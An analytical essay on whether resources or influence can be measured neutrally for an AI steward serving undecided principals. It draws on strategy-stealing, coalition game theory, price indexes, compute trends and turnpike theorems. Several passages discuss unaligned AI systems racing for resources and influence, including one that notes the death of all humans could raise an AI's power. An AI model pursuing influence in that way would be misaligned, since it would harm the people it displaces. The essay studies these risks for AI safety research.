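# Whether a Value-Neutral Measure of Resources or Influence Can Be Defined

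## Gathering influence for people who have not decided what they want

A value-neutral measure of resources or influence would measure how well placed someone is to shape the future, and would not depend on any particular view of what the future should contain. Money is a familiar candidate. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and working for human ends, have proposed several others, including the number of futures an agent can bring about and what it could achieve, averaged across many possible goals. Whether any such measure can be neutral depends partly on mathematics and partly on what "neutral" means.

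The problem comes up when an AI system (the steward) holds land, money and computers for people who have not yet settled what they want done with them (undecided principals). The principals may think for a long time, and they could end up with any of several value systems, meaning sets of final goals. Meanwhile other parties compete for the same resources, so the steward has to gather resources or influence for the principals before they decide. To do that, it needs some way to tell whether it has more or less.

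### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI systems (systems whose goals are not the ones people wanted them to have) control 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things humans like. Humans with aligned AI systems, which try to do what people want, could copy the unaligned systems' plan for gaining influence. This answers the worry that a small rival with a clear goal and superhuman planning would grow faster than everyone else and finish with nearly everything. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as much as the rival has, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the rival does. By symmetry, each of the hundred parties should finish with a hundredth of the influence,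 which leaves the humans with 99% in total.

This works only if the rival's plan has a human counterpart. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible" influence, meaning influence the humans can decide how to use later. The human side "steals" the strategy in the game-theory sense: its AI runs whatever procedure would have led the rival to its plan, without spying on the rival.

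People who have not decided what they want need influence that stays flexible. A rival that wants paperclips can turn its steel into paperclips as it goes, but people who copied it exactly would end up with paperclips instead of steel they could use for something else. They need a plan that matches the rival's up to the last step and leaves that step open. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes whatever utilitarians turn out to want.

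This is easy to believe for ordinary acquisition, since the aligned AI can make the same trades and send the money to a different account. Christiano is less sure about, for example, a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre may advance one set of values and have no equivalent for another. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI at all. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the failures. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, sorted most of the eleven into groups. In some cases, influence is intrinsically easier to gather for one goal than for another, for instance because it is easier to check whether an AI or an institution is serving that goal. In others, the contest is not over a fixed total, or people want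 things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive.

### Equal groups, equal shares

A proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* supports the symmetry step. In the game, n players each choose an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ), where the A's are the actions and X is a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if swapping the players only swaps their shares.

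Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how the remaining players, the opposition, choose their actions. Then it can secure at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X is. The coalition splits into k−1 groups the size of the opposition, with any leftover players acting as they like, and each group independently draws its actions from the opposition's own distribution. By symmetry, all k groups have the same expected share. Since the shares sum to 1, the opposition's expected share is at most 1/k. Christiano's case is k = 100.

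The guarantee has limits. Taylor also constructs a game in which any majority can take almost everything. Each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number split the whole prize. A majority that agrees on a random number always wins, and an outsider matches it only one time in k, so no general strategy can protect a minority. A commenter on the post points out that even coalitions with close to two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half. The coalition must also know something about its opponents' strategies. Taylor adds that in the real world the right move depends on one's circumstances, so one has to copy a way of turning those circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. It isn't obvious how to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

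The fixed total has drawn the sharpest criticism. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which at most one of two players can win. The cautious player values her own victory at 3, her opponent's at 2 and joint ruin at 0. The single-minded player values his own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. She moves first and can surrender, press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both, or pass the button to him on the same terms. If both pass, each wins with probability one half. If she passed, he would press, because his expected value would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 1.5 from passing. Her expected value is therefore 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so she surrenders. The single-minded player wins without either of them pressing the button,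 because he is more willing to risk ruin and she cannot copy that willingness.

Someone replying in the same thread argues that once people have mostly solved alignment, the contest is close to unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about long-run resources, with a few exceptions. Dai disagrees, pointing to war and to races in which colonizers burn resources to get ahead. But waste alone doesn't necessarily undermine the symmetry argument. In Dai's toy model of such a race, two players each hold half a galaxy and burn part of it to compete for a second one. Each burns half of what it has, they divide the second galaxy evenly, and both finish with 0.75 galaxies instead of the 1 they would have had if neither had burned anything. The total shrinks, but their shares stay equal. A competitor that doesn't mind the waste is a harder case. Carlsmith uses "locust-like" to describe value systems concerned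 only with growing and consuming. A competitor with such values loses nothing it cares about by burning a galaxy for a little extra speed, while anyone who had plans for that galaxy loses a great deal.

### Comparing amounts of influence

Even if the total is fixed and the situation is perfectly symmetric, the assumption still refers to a "similar amount" of influence. This is harmless in Taylor's games, where shares are numbers by definition, but in other settings someone has to specify what quantity is being divided.

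Christiano had met the difficulty in an earlier essay, *Scalable AI control*, where he wanted to compare how effectively AI systems pursue quite different values. He argued that the comparison makes sense only because many values share instrumental subgoals, intermediate aims such as getting money that help with almost any final goal. He proposed comparing the systems by their performance on those subgoals. Taylor quotes the passage in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* but adds that the subgoals are not totally shared, since power has several dimensions and some kinds of power suit some values better.

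Taylor's example is a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. People disagree about which, and no argument will settle it, so some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. The question of who has more power then has no single answer, because each person has one amount of power under a green sun and another under a blue one. For a user who hasn't made up their mind, Taylor suggests that the AI match everyone else's mix. If 60% of all panels absorb green, it puts 60% of the user's panel budget into green and 40% into blue. A user with a tenth of all panels then keeps a tenth of the energy production under either sun, though backing the right colour would have produced more. Taylor thinks the method extends to preferences about which times and places matter.

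Copying the crowd is a clever way to do without a neutral measure, but it protects only a user's relative position. If nobody buys blue panels and the sun turns blue, a user who copied the crowd has no power, like everyone else. Dai raised a version of this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He wrote that an unaligned AI might use up resources that matter for human goals to obtain resources that matter for its own, and that if an aligned AI copied it, people would discover too late what they had needed. He then withdrew the objection because Christiano intended the arrangement to be temporary, ending (within about a thousand years, say) before anyone had reached most of the universe's resources. That answers the objection for distant galaxies, but it is less help to someone whose final values turn out to concern a particular forest on Earth.

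An informal explainer, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, goes further and observes that what counts as power differs between sets of values. The death of every human might increase an AI's power, but it plainly would not increase humanity's. The explainer proposes copying the rival's way of thinking rather than its actions. That may well produce better plans, but the steward still has to know what makes a plan good.

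### States, actions and goals

The more technical proposals for measuring influence share a few terms. A state is a description of the world at a given moment, in whatever detail matters. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to another state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number, with higher numbers for states that are better according to that goal. In textbook reinforcement learning, where a system learns by collecting rewards, the agent perceives its reward at every step. But goals often concern things their holder never sees. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a donor in Dominica whose money saves a life in Africa.

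The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function, is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. Later rewards usually count somewhat less than earlier ones. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 for each year a forest stands, with each year counting nine tenths as much as the year before. If the forest's owner can protect it indefinitely, the optimal value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the owner has sold the forest and the buyer has felled it for good, the optimal value is 0, even if the sale made the former owner rich. Under a goal that rewarded computer chips, the state after the sale could easily have the higher optimal value, because the money could buy chips.

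The steward and principals also face the Goodhart effect, in which a measure diverges from what it stood for once someone optimizes it. Wealth may be a decent guide to how much a person can do, as long as nobody searches very hard for ways to raise it. A strong optimizer will search hard and find cases in which wealth rises while the ability to do anything worthwhile falls. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter in an introductory series on AI safety, describes the worry more generally, warning that an AI whose motivation is only slightly off from the intended one can bring about wildly different outcomes.

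### Three options for a steward

An example with invented numbers shows where neutrality gets difficult. A steward's principals may come to value many digital minds (A), wild nature (B), or fair institutions (C). The steward can sell a forest and buy chips (SELL), keep its present mix of assets (HOLD), or spend on trust and alliances (ALLY). The number under each value system is the probability that its holders can still attain their central goal later. This probability is also the optimal value for an undiscounted reward function that gives 1 if they attain the goal.

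| Option | A: many digital minds | B: wild nature | C: fair institutions | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELL | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 120 |
| HOLD | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 |
| ALLY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 80 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every value system and better for at least one. Here no option dominates any other, because SELL is best for A, HOLD for B and ALLY for C.

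Whether a measure can rank the three neutrally depends on what "neutral" means. In the weakest sense, a measure is neutral if it is silent, meaning that its definition mentions no values. Market value is silent because it is calculated from prices alone. Yet it ranks SELL first, HOLD second and ALLY last, which is A's order and the reverse of C's.

A measure can instead treat all value systems alike, so that swapping the labels A, B and C would change nothing. Averaging the three probabilities meets this condition and puts ALLY first with 0.63, ahead of HOLD with 0.60 and SELL with 0.50. Scoring each option by its lowest probability also meets it, but puts HOLD first with 0.6, ahead of ALLY with 0.5 and SELL with 0.1. Someone still has to choose between the two rules, and holders of B and C will disagree on the choice.

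Unanimous neutrality is a stricter standard that requires every value system to accept the measure's ranking. No ranking of SELL, HOLD and ALLY can meet it, because the three value systems put them in different orders.

The strategy-stealing argument needs the unanimous kind, at least roughly. Suppose the rival AI wants digital minds and chooses SELL, and a group of humans with equal holdings does the same. Measured in money or chips, the humans have kept pace, as Taylor's theorem implies. They really have kept pace if they later settle on A, but if they settle on B, they have a 0.1 chance of getting what they want, where HOLD would have left them 0.6. An even-handed average would not rescue the argument, because people who end up with one value system gain nothing from a high score averaged over the others. Undecided principals need "a similar amount of flexible influence" to mean an amount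 they would recognize as similar whichever value system they reach.

These invented numbers don't show how often a real steward would face a choice like this one. Christiano expects most kinds of resource gathering that serve one set of values to serve others too. If he is right, such choices would be rare or would matter only at the margin.

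## Money and computing power as measures

Money is the obvious thing to gather for people who haven't decided what they want. It buys most of what people value, anyone can count it, and a steward can report its holdings in dollars without a theory of what makes a forest or a digital mind worth having. In the discussion under his post, Christiano gave "Make me money" as an example of what a user might ask of an AI, along with a request to keep the user in control of the company that earns it. He thought asking for flexible influence directly would be even better.

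Wei Dai objected that these requests were much broader than the ones in Christiano's earlier essays, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests to argue that such an AI is safe and on broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano replied that the deployed AI would learn from an even smarter one, whose valuations of resources would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources will be helpful. That might keep the steward from overlooking something useful. But how helpful a resource is depends on the purpose, so the valuations need a source, and market prices are one that already exists.

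### Whose valuations prices record

A price depends on what current buyers want and how much they can pay. Suppose that villagers who love a forest can raise $1 million to protect it, while a chip maker offers $2 million for the site. (These numbers, and those in the forest and chip examples below, are invented.) The forest goes on the steward's books at about $2 million. If the villagers were three times as rich and gave the same fraction of their wealth, they would offer $3 million, and the steward would look richer while owning the same trees. By counting in dollars, the steward adopts the valuations of current buyers, giving more weight to those with more money.

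A reasonable defense of using money as a measure is that the principals will eventually have to trade with other people, and prices are the terms on which they can do so. If the principals decided tomorrow what they wanted, and all of it were for sale, today's prices would be the right exchange rates, no matter who had set them.

Many of the things the principals might want have no price. In the example of the three options, ALLY spends part of the steward's holdings on trust and alliances. By market value, that part is lost because nobody can sell an ally's goodwill, so SELL ranks first and ALLY last, 20 below HOLD. Yet if the principals come to want fair institutions, that 20 may have been the steward's best spending. An accountant could record the goodwill at cost, which would bring ALLY level with HOLD, but the cost of winning an ally is a poor guide to how much the ally will help.

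Even where a price exists, a large holder can't count on getting it. Suppose the steward owns 100,000 hectares of forest and values it at $100 million because similar land last sold for $1,000 a hectare. If every 1,000 hectares it sells lowers the price by $5, the price will fall to about $500 by the end, and the whole sale will bring in roughly $75 million. Principals who later want to buy that much forest will likewise push the price up. A steward for a few people can ignore this, but in Christiano's example humans hold 99% of all resources. They could never sell all their holdings at once, because the only outside buyer has 1%.

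Much wealth also consists of claims, such as shares, bank deposits and title deeds, which are worth only what courts or other institutions will enforce. This is a serious problem for people who may deliberate for decades, because a steward that neglects those institutions could show rising wealth every year until the courts stop enforcing its claims.

Enforcement may also be easier for some value systems than for others. In his comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, Finnveden notes that some goals are easier to check, that people can more easily coordinate around simple goals, and that some values need living humans to work out what to spend the resources on. A trust that has to run as many digital minds as possible could carry on without its founders, and an auditor could count the minds. A trust for fair institutions needs people who can recognize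 a fair institution. If each trust has $1 billion, they have equal wealth, but the first is much more likely to spend it as its founders intended.

### Wealth and share of wealth

Measuring resources in dollars does not settle whether the steward should maximize its wealth or its share of the world's wealth. Suppose it holds $100 of the world's $1,000 and has invented a better battery. If it licenses the design to everyone, its wealth rises to $150 and the world's to $2,000. If it keeps the design secret, its wealth rises to $130 and the world's to $1,040. Licensing gives it more wealth than secrecy does, but lowers its share from 10% to 7.5%, while secrecy raises its share to 12.5%.

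Principals who turn out to want vaccines or a concert hall are better off with 150 than with 130, as long as licensing doesn't raise the price of what they need. Principals who want political influence, or a continent's last old forest, must outbid other people, so they are better off with 12.5% of the world's money than with 7.5%. Choosing whether to measure wealth or share of wealth therefore favours some values over others.

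The strategy-stealing argument concerns shares, since Taylor's theorem is about dividing a fixed total. In Dai's race for a second galaxy, someone who only wanted to keep pace with a rival would have lost nothing, while someone who wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would have lost a quarter of what they could have had. Anyone who argues that growth serves every final goal has to specify whether they mean growth in someone's share of resources or in the total amount they hold.

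### Two goods and two years

Even a steward that decides to measure amounts will have trouble when prices change. Suppose the only things to buy are computer chips and hectares of forest, and each costs 1. Over a year, the steward's money grows from 100 to 120, but the price of a chip falls to 0.5 and the price of a hectare rises to 2. Whether the steward has become richer depends on what its principals want to buy.

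| What the principals want | With 100 in year one | With 120 in year two | Cost-of-living index | Change in real wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 100 chips | 240 chips | 0.5 | 140% richer |
| Forest only | 100 hectares | 60 hectares | 2 | 40% poorer |
| One chip with every hectare | 50 pairs | 48 pairs | 1.25 | 4% poorer |
| A flexible mix | 50 chips, 50 hectares | 120 chips, 30 hectares | 1 | 20% richer |

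In the last row, the principals' wellbeing is the square root of chips times hectares, so they always spend half their money on each. Their wellbeing rises from 50 to 60, and all four rows describe the same 120.

Economists call this the index-number problem. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs worked out an answer for a single household with known preferences, and *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) presents it in modern form. Let C(u, p) be the least money the household needs to reach wellbeing level u at prices p. The true cost-of-living index is C(u, p¹)/C(u, p⁰), where p⁰ are the old prices and p¹ the new ones. The steward's money grew by a factor of 1.2, so its real wealth changed by a factor of 1.2 divided by the index. That factor is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 for principals who want only chips and 1.2/2 = 0.6 for those who want only forest.

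Statisticians can't observe C, but they can observe what people buy. They can price the household's old purchases at the new prices and divide by what those purchases originally cost, which gives the Laspeyres index. This can't be lower than the true index at the old level of wellbeing, because the household could buy the same things again and may find a cheaper way to be equally well off. The Paasche index makes the same comparison for the new purchases and errs in the opposite direction. For the flexible household in the table, the Laspeyres index is 125/100, or 1.25, and the Paasche index is 120/150, or 0.8. The square root of their product, known as the Fisher index, is 1, the same as the true index. Diewert shows that the Fisher index equals the true index for a family of preferences that includes this household's.

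A statistician can therefore estimate a household's true cost of living without asking about its preferences. But the method works because the household knows what it wants and has already bought it. Undecided principals have not yet bought anything based on their final values. If the steward used its own purchases instead, the index would depend on the steward's guess about what the principals will want.

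### When wealth drops out of the index

The index for a single household can also depend on how rich it is. Suppose some principals want 30 hectares of forest before anything else, and after that as many chips as possible. With 40 to spend in year one, they buy 30 hectares and 10 chips. The same purchases cost 65 in year two, so their cost of living has risen by about 63%. With the same values and prices but 400 to spend in year one, they would buy 30 hectares and 370 chips. Those purchases would cost only 245 in year two, so their cost of living would have fallen by about 39%.

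This dependence disappears when preferences are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if wellbeing can be measured on a scale where multiplying every quantity by the same number multiplies wellbeing by that number, so that f(λq) = λf(q), where q is the list of quantities and f gives the wellbeing they produce. People with such preferences who become ten times as rich at the same prices buy ten times as much of everything. C(u, p) then equals u times c(p), where c(p) is the cost of one unit of wellbeing. Because u cancels from the ratio, the index is c(p¹)/c(p⁰) however rich the household is.

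Diewert traces this result to a 1926 paper by Konüs and Byushgens, and credits the wider theory to Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974). He points out that real households don't behave this way, because they change the mix of what they buy as they get richer.

More importantly for the steward, the function c still depends on whose preferences are used. All four value systems in the table are homothetic, yet their indexes range from 0.5 to 2. Homothetic preferences make the index independent of how much people have, but not of what they want, which undecided principals haven't settled.

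Economists have long treated real income as a question about welfare, as the title of Amartya Sen's 1979 survey, *The Welfare Basis of Real Income Comparisons*, suggests. If the steward serves many people, distribution also matters, and simply adding up their dollars would not distinguish a billion for one of them from a billion spread over all of them. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) developed a way to compare national incomes at market prices while accounting for how welfare is distributed among individuals.

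Money still supports some comparisons that everyone can accept. If every price rises by the same factor, every value system's index rises by that factor, so all the indexes give the same result on whether the steward is richer. When prices move apart, each index still lies between the smallest and the largest price change, because no collection of goods can rise in price by more than its fastest-rising item. In the example, a steward with more than 200 in year two would be richer by all four indexes, and one with less than 50 would be poorer by all four. For amounts between those figures, such as 120, the indexes can give different results. If chips kept halving in price and forest kept doubling, the range would stretch from 12.5 to 800 after three years, so the longer people needed to think, the more trouble they would have telling whether their steward was doing well.

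The same reasoning would make SELL harmless if the steward could be sure of buying the forest back at today's price. With 120 instead of 100, it could do so and have 20 left over. SELL would then dominate HOLD, and principals who came to value wild nature would have no reason to object. Their chance of success falls to 0.1 only because the steward can't count on reversing the sale. The buyer may fell the trees, or the price may rise while the principals deliberate. Market value is therefore a reasonable measure for trades that the steward can easily reverse, but a bad one for a sale that ends with a felled forest.

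### Computing power

Physical units seem not to depend on other people's valuations at all. Computing power, or compute, is often counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. The count is the same whoever owns the chip, and it doesn't change when rich people's tastes change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier of AI.

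Forecasters and lawmakers already use computing power as a rough gauge of power or danger. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, tracks the shares of the world's AI computing power that rival companies and countries hold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses an absolute amount instead, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

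The amount of compute used and the amount needed for a given level of performance can move in opposite directions very quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. It also cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, so the same performance needs less and less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and reached higher but broadly consistent estimates.

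Suppose a steward keeps the same chips for three years while these trends continue. Its chips can then do work that would have taken between 8 and 216 times as many chips at the start, but the largest training runs have grown 125-fold. The steward can do far more than before, yet it is much further behind the biggest developers. Principals who want to cure a disease are better off, while those who need to match a rival's best system may well have lost ground.

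Real prices for AI show the same split. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. After setting aside cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer.

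If a job costs $1 with the best AI of the day and its cost follows these trends, then a year later it costs 10 to 20 cents with an AI of the old quality and $3 to $18 with the new best one. A budget of $100, which used to pay for 100 jobs, now pays for 500 to 1,000 at the old standard or between 5 and 33 at the new one. This repeats the comparison in the table of chips and forest, using observed trends instead of invented prices. The rates are uncertain. On the science test, the price of the highest band of performance fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold, and the software data are too limited to rule out no progress.

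### A unit of compute in different hands

The effect of one more unit of compute also seems to depend on how much compute its owner already has. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested gave less than a factor of 10 in total, and they estimate that others from the literature add less than another factor of 10.

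They argue that much of the remaining gain appears only at larger scales. In their experiments, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding level. They estimate a factor of about 77 for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. They also estimate that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explain 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so much of this relies on extrapolation.

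If they are right, a hundred small stewards with one unit of compute each can do less than one steward with a hundred units, even though the totals are equal. The 99 human groups in Christiano's example would do better to pool their chips for a large training run than to each copy the rival on their own. The result also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, because the same series of improvements can look exponential compared with one algorithm and like no progress compared with another. Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose which year's purchases to use in a price index.

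One might try to avoid these problems by measuring what AI systems can do instead of the compute behind them. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. In their formula, a model's score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with C − D, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

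The authors use one number for simplicity, while acknowledging that it can't fully describe what a model can do. The number predicts many scores well, but Anthropic's Claude models tended to score above its predictions on a coding test and below them on a test that includes images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The authors take this as weak evidence that the companies optimized for different abilities. A steward that trains its own models also has to choose which abilities to optimize for, and the principals may end up wanting the ones it passed over.

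Chips also lose value while the principals are thinking. In their study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. If the resale value of chips fell at the same rate, $100 of chips would be worth $70 after one year, $34 after three and less than $3 after ten. A shortage could keep resale prices higher, and wear could push them lower. Unused computing time also can't be saved for later. A steward that wants compute available in thirty years has to keep replacing its chips, so for most of that time it depends on having enough money to buy new ones.

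### Control per joule

Energy doesn't become obsolete, and a joule is the same amount of energy in any century. But what people can do with it depends on its form, on where and when they have it, and heavily on how they use it. For example, one machine may turn a joule into a precise movement, while another may turn it into waste heat.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring how much control an agent gets for the energy it uses. They start from empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, measured in bits, and divide it by the energy the actions take. The measure is the largest value of I(A; O)/E[c(A)] over all ways of choosing actions, where I(A; O) is the information that the actions A carry about the later observation O, and E[c(A)] is the energy the actions are expected to use,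 in joules.

Suppose a robot can set a valve to any of eight positions and tell them apart afterwards. That gives it 3 bits of control, since 2³ = 8. If each setting takes 6 joules of movement, the robot gets 0.5 bits per joule. If we also count the 24 joules its computer uses to choose and carry out the setting, the figure drops to 0.1. If its sensor can only tell open from shut, the same valve gives it 1 bit of control, or about 0.03 bits per joule counting all 30 joules.

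Takahashi and Hayashi describe their results as relative to a benchmark, and they ask anyone who reports them to specify which energy flows count, how far ahead the agent looks, how finely it can distinguish outcomes and what counts as doing nothing. Without a sensible baseline, a robot that waits while the world changes might seem to gain control without using energy. They recommend reporting the control available at each energy budget, because a single ratio of control to energy can be misleading when the budget is close to zero. A small, efficient thermostat could have a better ratio than a power station that supplies a city, so a steward that maximized the ratio might end up with very little total control.

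The paper applies the same approach to learning, where the result also depends on the choice of benchmark. It compares two language models, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules to train and could compress a test text of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by about 450 million more bits, a gain of roughly 0.1 bits per joule. If the test text were ten times as long and each model compressed it at the same rate as before, the same training would score about 1 bit per joule.

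Physics limits how many lasting bits an agent can record per joule if the agent reuses its memory and every resource it uses is counted. Each bit then requires at least about k_BT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far more than any current hardware achieves. But Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the limit fails if someone else supplies blank memory that isn't counted. The agent can then record information while using almost no energy of its own, so its number of bits per joule can be arbitrarily high.

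A steward's accounts can have the same gap. If they record only metered electricity, they leave out the valley that a power company flooded to build a dam. Principals who come to care about wild nature would want the valley included, though those who want digital minds might not mind leaving it out. A count of bits also doesn't distinguish between setting a valve with eight positions and deciding which of eight forests to save. This distinction hardly matters for comparing the efficiency of machines, which is what Takahashi and Hayashi designed their measure to do, but it matters a lot for measuring influence.

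### Who pays for the conversion

Every resource suits the value systems that can use it directly. Suppose that each exchange loses a fifth of the asset's value through fees and poor prices, and that the steward holds chips worth 100. Principals who want digital minds can run them on the chips and lose nothing. Principals who want wild nature have to sell the chips for money and then buy forest, which leaves them with 64. If the steward had held forest worth 100, the figures would be reversed. If it had held money, each group would make one exchange and have 80 left.

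The best argument for money is probably that a steward that holds it gives no group a head start, and all groups lose the same amount when they exchange it for what they want, as long as their exchanges cost the same. But forests are harder to buy and sell than chips, and people who want fair institutions may be unable to buy them at any price.

Compute is useful for much more than digital minds. The steward could use it to plan nature reserves or check public accounts for fraud, and these uses will get cheaper if the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. That would narrow the gap in how useful compute is to different value systems, but not close it, because an AI that can design a reserve in an afternoon would still need centuries to replace an old forest. Principals who want fair institutions could get a lot of help from AI in drafting rules and auditing officials, provided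 the steward hadn't lost everyone else's trust by buying up the chips.

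## When one growth plan suits every final goal

A steward that converts chips into forest may lose a third of their value, but the loss hardly matters if its holdings have already grown a thousandfold. If the same growth plan were best for every final goal until shortly before the end, a steward could follow that plan and let its principals choose a goal later. Economists have proved results of this kind, known as turnpike theorems, since the late 1950s. Those theorems concern national economies and investors, so applying them to an AI steward is an extrapolation.

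### Grow first, choose later

Suppose a steward has one machine and 20 periods. In each period it can either build more machines, which multiplies its stock by 1.5, or turn each machine into 3 units of X or 3 units of Y. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Principals who want X could have 3 units after one period. But if the steward builds machines for 19 periods, it will have about 2,217 machines (1.5¹⁹), which it can turn into about 6,650 units of X in the last period. The arithmetic is the same for principals who want Y, so whether there are 20 periods or 200, both groups want the steward to build machines until the last period and disagree only about what it should make then.

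In this small economy, the number of machines is neutral in the strictest sense, because both groups would rank any two stocks of machines the same way. That would be true even if each machine made only one unit of Y. People who love Y would end up with a third as much Y, but they would have no reason to change the plan.

Real economies have many kinds of capital, and they usually grow fastest with a particular mix of them, such as a certain number of power stations per factory. In a 1958 textbook, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that a planner with a distant target should first move to the fastest-growing mix, whatever the target is. They compared this mix to a turnpike, a fast toll road that is worth a detour on a long journey. They wrote that "even if it is not the desired one, it is temporarily optimal" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control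 and beyond*).

In *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (1973, first published in 1961), Radner considered planners who care only about what they have at the end. He proved that their best plans stay close to the fastest-growing mix in all but a limited number of periods, and that this number doesn't depend on the plan's length.

The proof uses prices at which the total value of the planner's stock can grow by at most a factor α per period, and it grows that fast on the turnpike. In any period when the mix is noticeably different from the turnpike's, the value grows by at most δα, where δ is less than 1. A plan that spends τ of its T periods off the turnpike therefore ends with at most δ^τ × α^T times the starting value. But the planner could have gone straight to the turnpike and ended with k × α^T times the starting value, where k is the fraction of value left after getting on and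 off the turnpike. The best plan must do at least as well, so δ^τ can't be smaller than k, which limits τ to a number of periods that doesn't depend on T.

If each period off the turnpike reduces value by 5%, and half the value survives getting on and off, the best plan spends at most 13 periods off it, whether the plan lasts a hundred periods or a thousand. The final goal affects this limit only through k. If the goal were so hard to reach from the turnpike that only a thousandth of the value survived, the limit would be 134 periods, and a hundred-period plan might never need to go near the turnpike.

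Later work relaxed some of the conditions. McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, proved a version in which efficient plans approach a wider set of production methods that includes the fastest-growing mix. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, let the available technology change over time and found that, under certain conditions, the prices associated with different efficient plans become nearly the same.

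A steward needs prices like these for its accounts because they come from the technology of production, not from current buyers. When the end date is far off, planners with different final goals should put nearly the same relative values on factories and power stations. If Radner's conditions held, a steward could add up its capital at those prices and get a total that all its principals would accept.

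### A good that growth uses up

Suppose the steward also holds 100 units of a good Z that nobody can produce, and each new machine uses up 0.04 units of it. Growing from one machine to 2,217 uses up about 89 units. Principals who love X or Y still get as much as before, but those who love Z are left with 11 units instead of 100, so they would want the steward to build no machines. A fourth group, whose wellbeing is the amount of X times the amount of Z, would want the steward to stop at about 1,250 machines, with half the Z left.

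Z could be an old forest, like the one the steward sells under SELL, or the trust of people who dislike what the steward is building. The steward can no longer use the number of machines as a neutral measure, and deciding how much Z is worth would amount to choosing among the groups. People who love X eventually have a reason to care about Z as well, once it is scarce. Another period of growth at full speed would require 133 units in total, so they would value Z, but only as an ingredient for that growth.

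Most of the damage comes late. After ten periods the steward has 58 machines and has used only 2.3 units of Z, while the nineteenth period alone uses nearly 30. If the principals make up their minds in the first half of the plan, those who turn out to love Z will have lost very little. This is a good reason for a steward to grow freely at first and more carefully later, but only if growth uses up Z gradually, rather than all at once, as when the first power station requires a dam that floods the only valley.

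### Final goals and goals along the way

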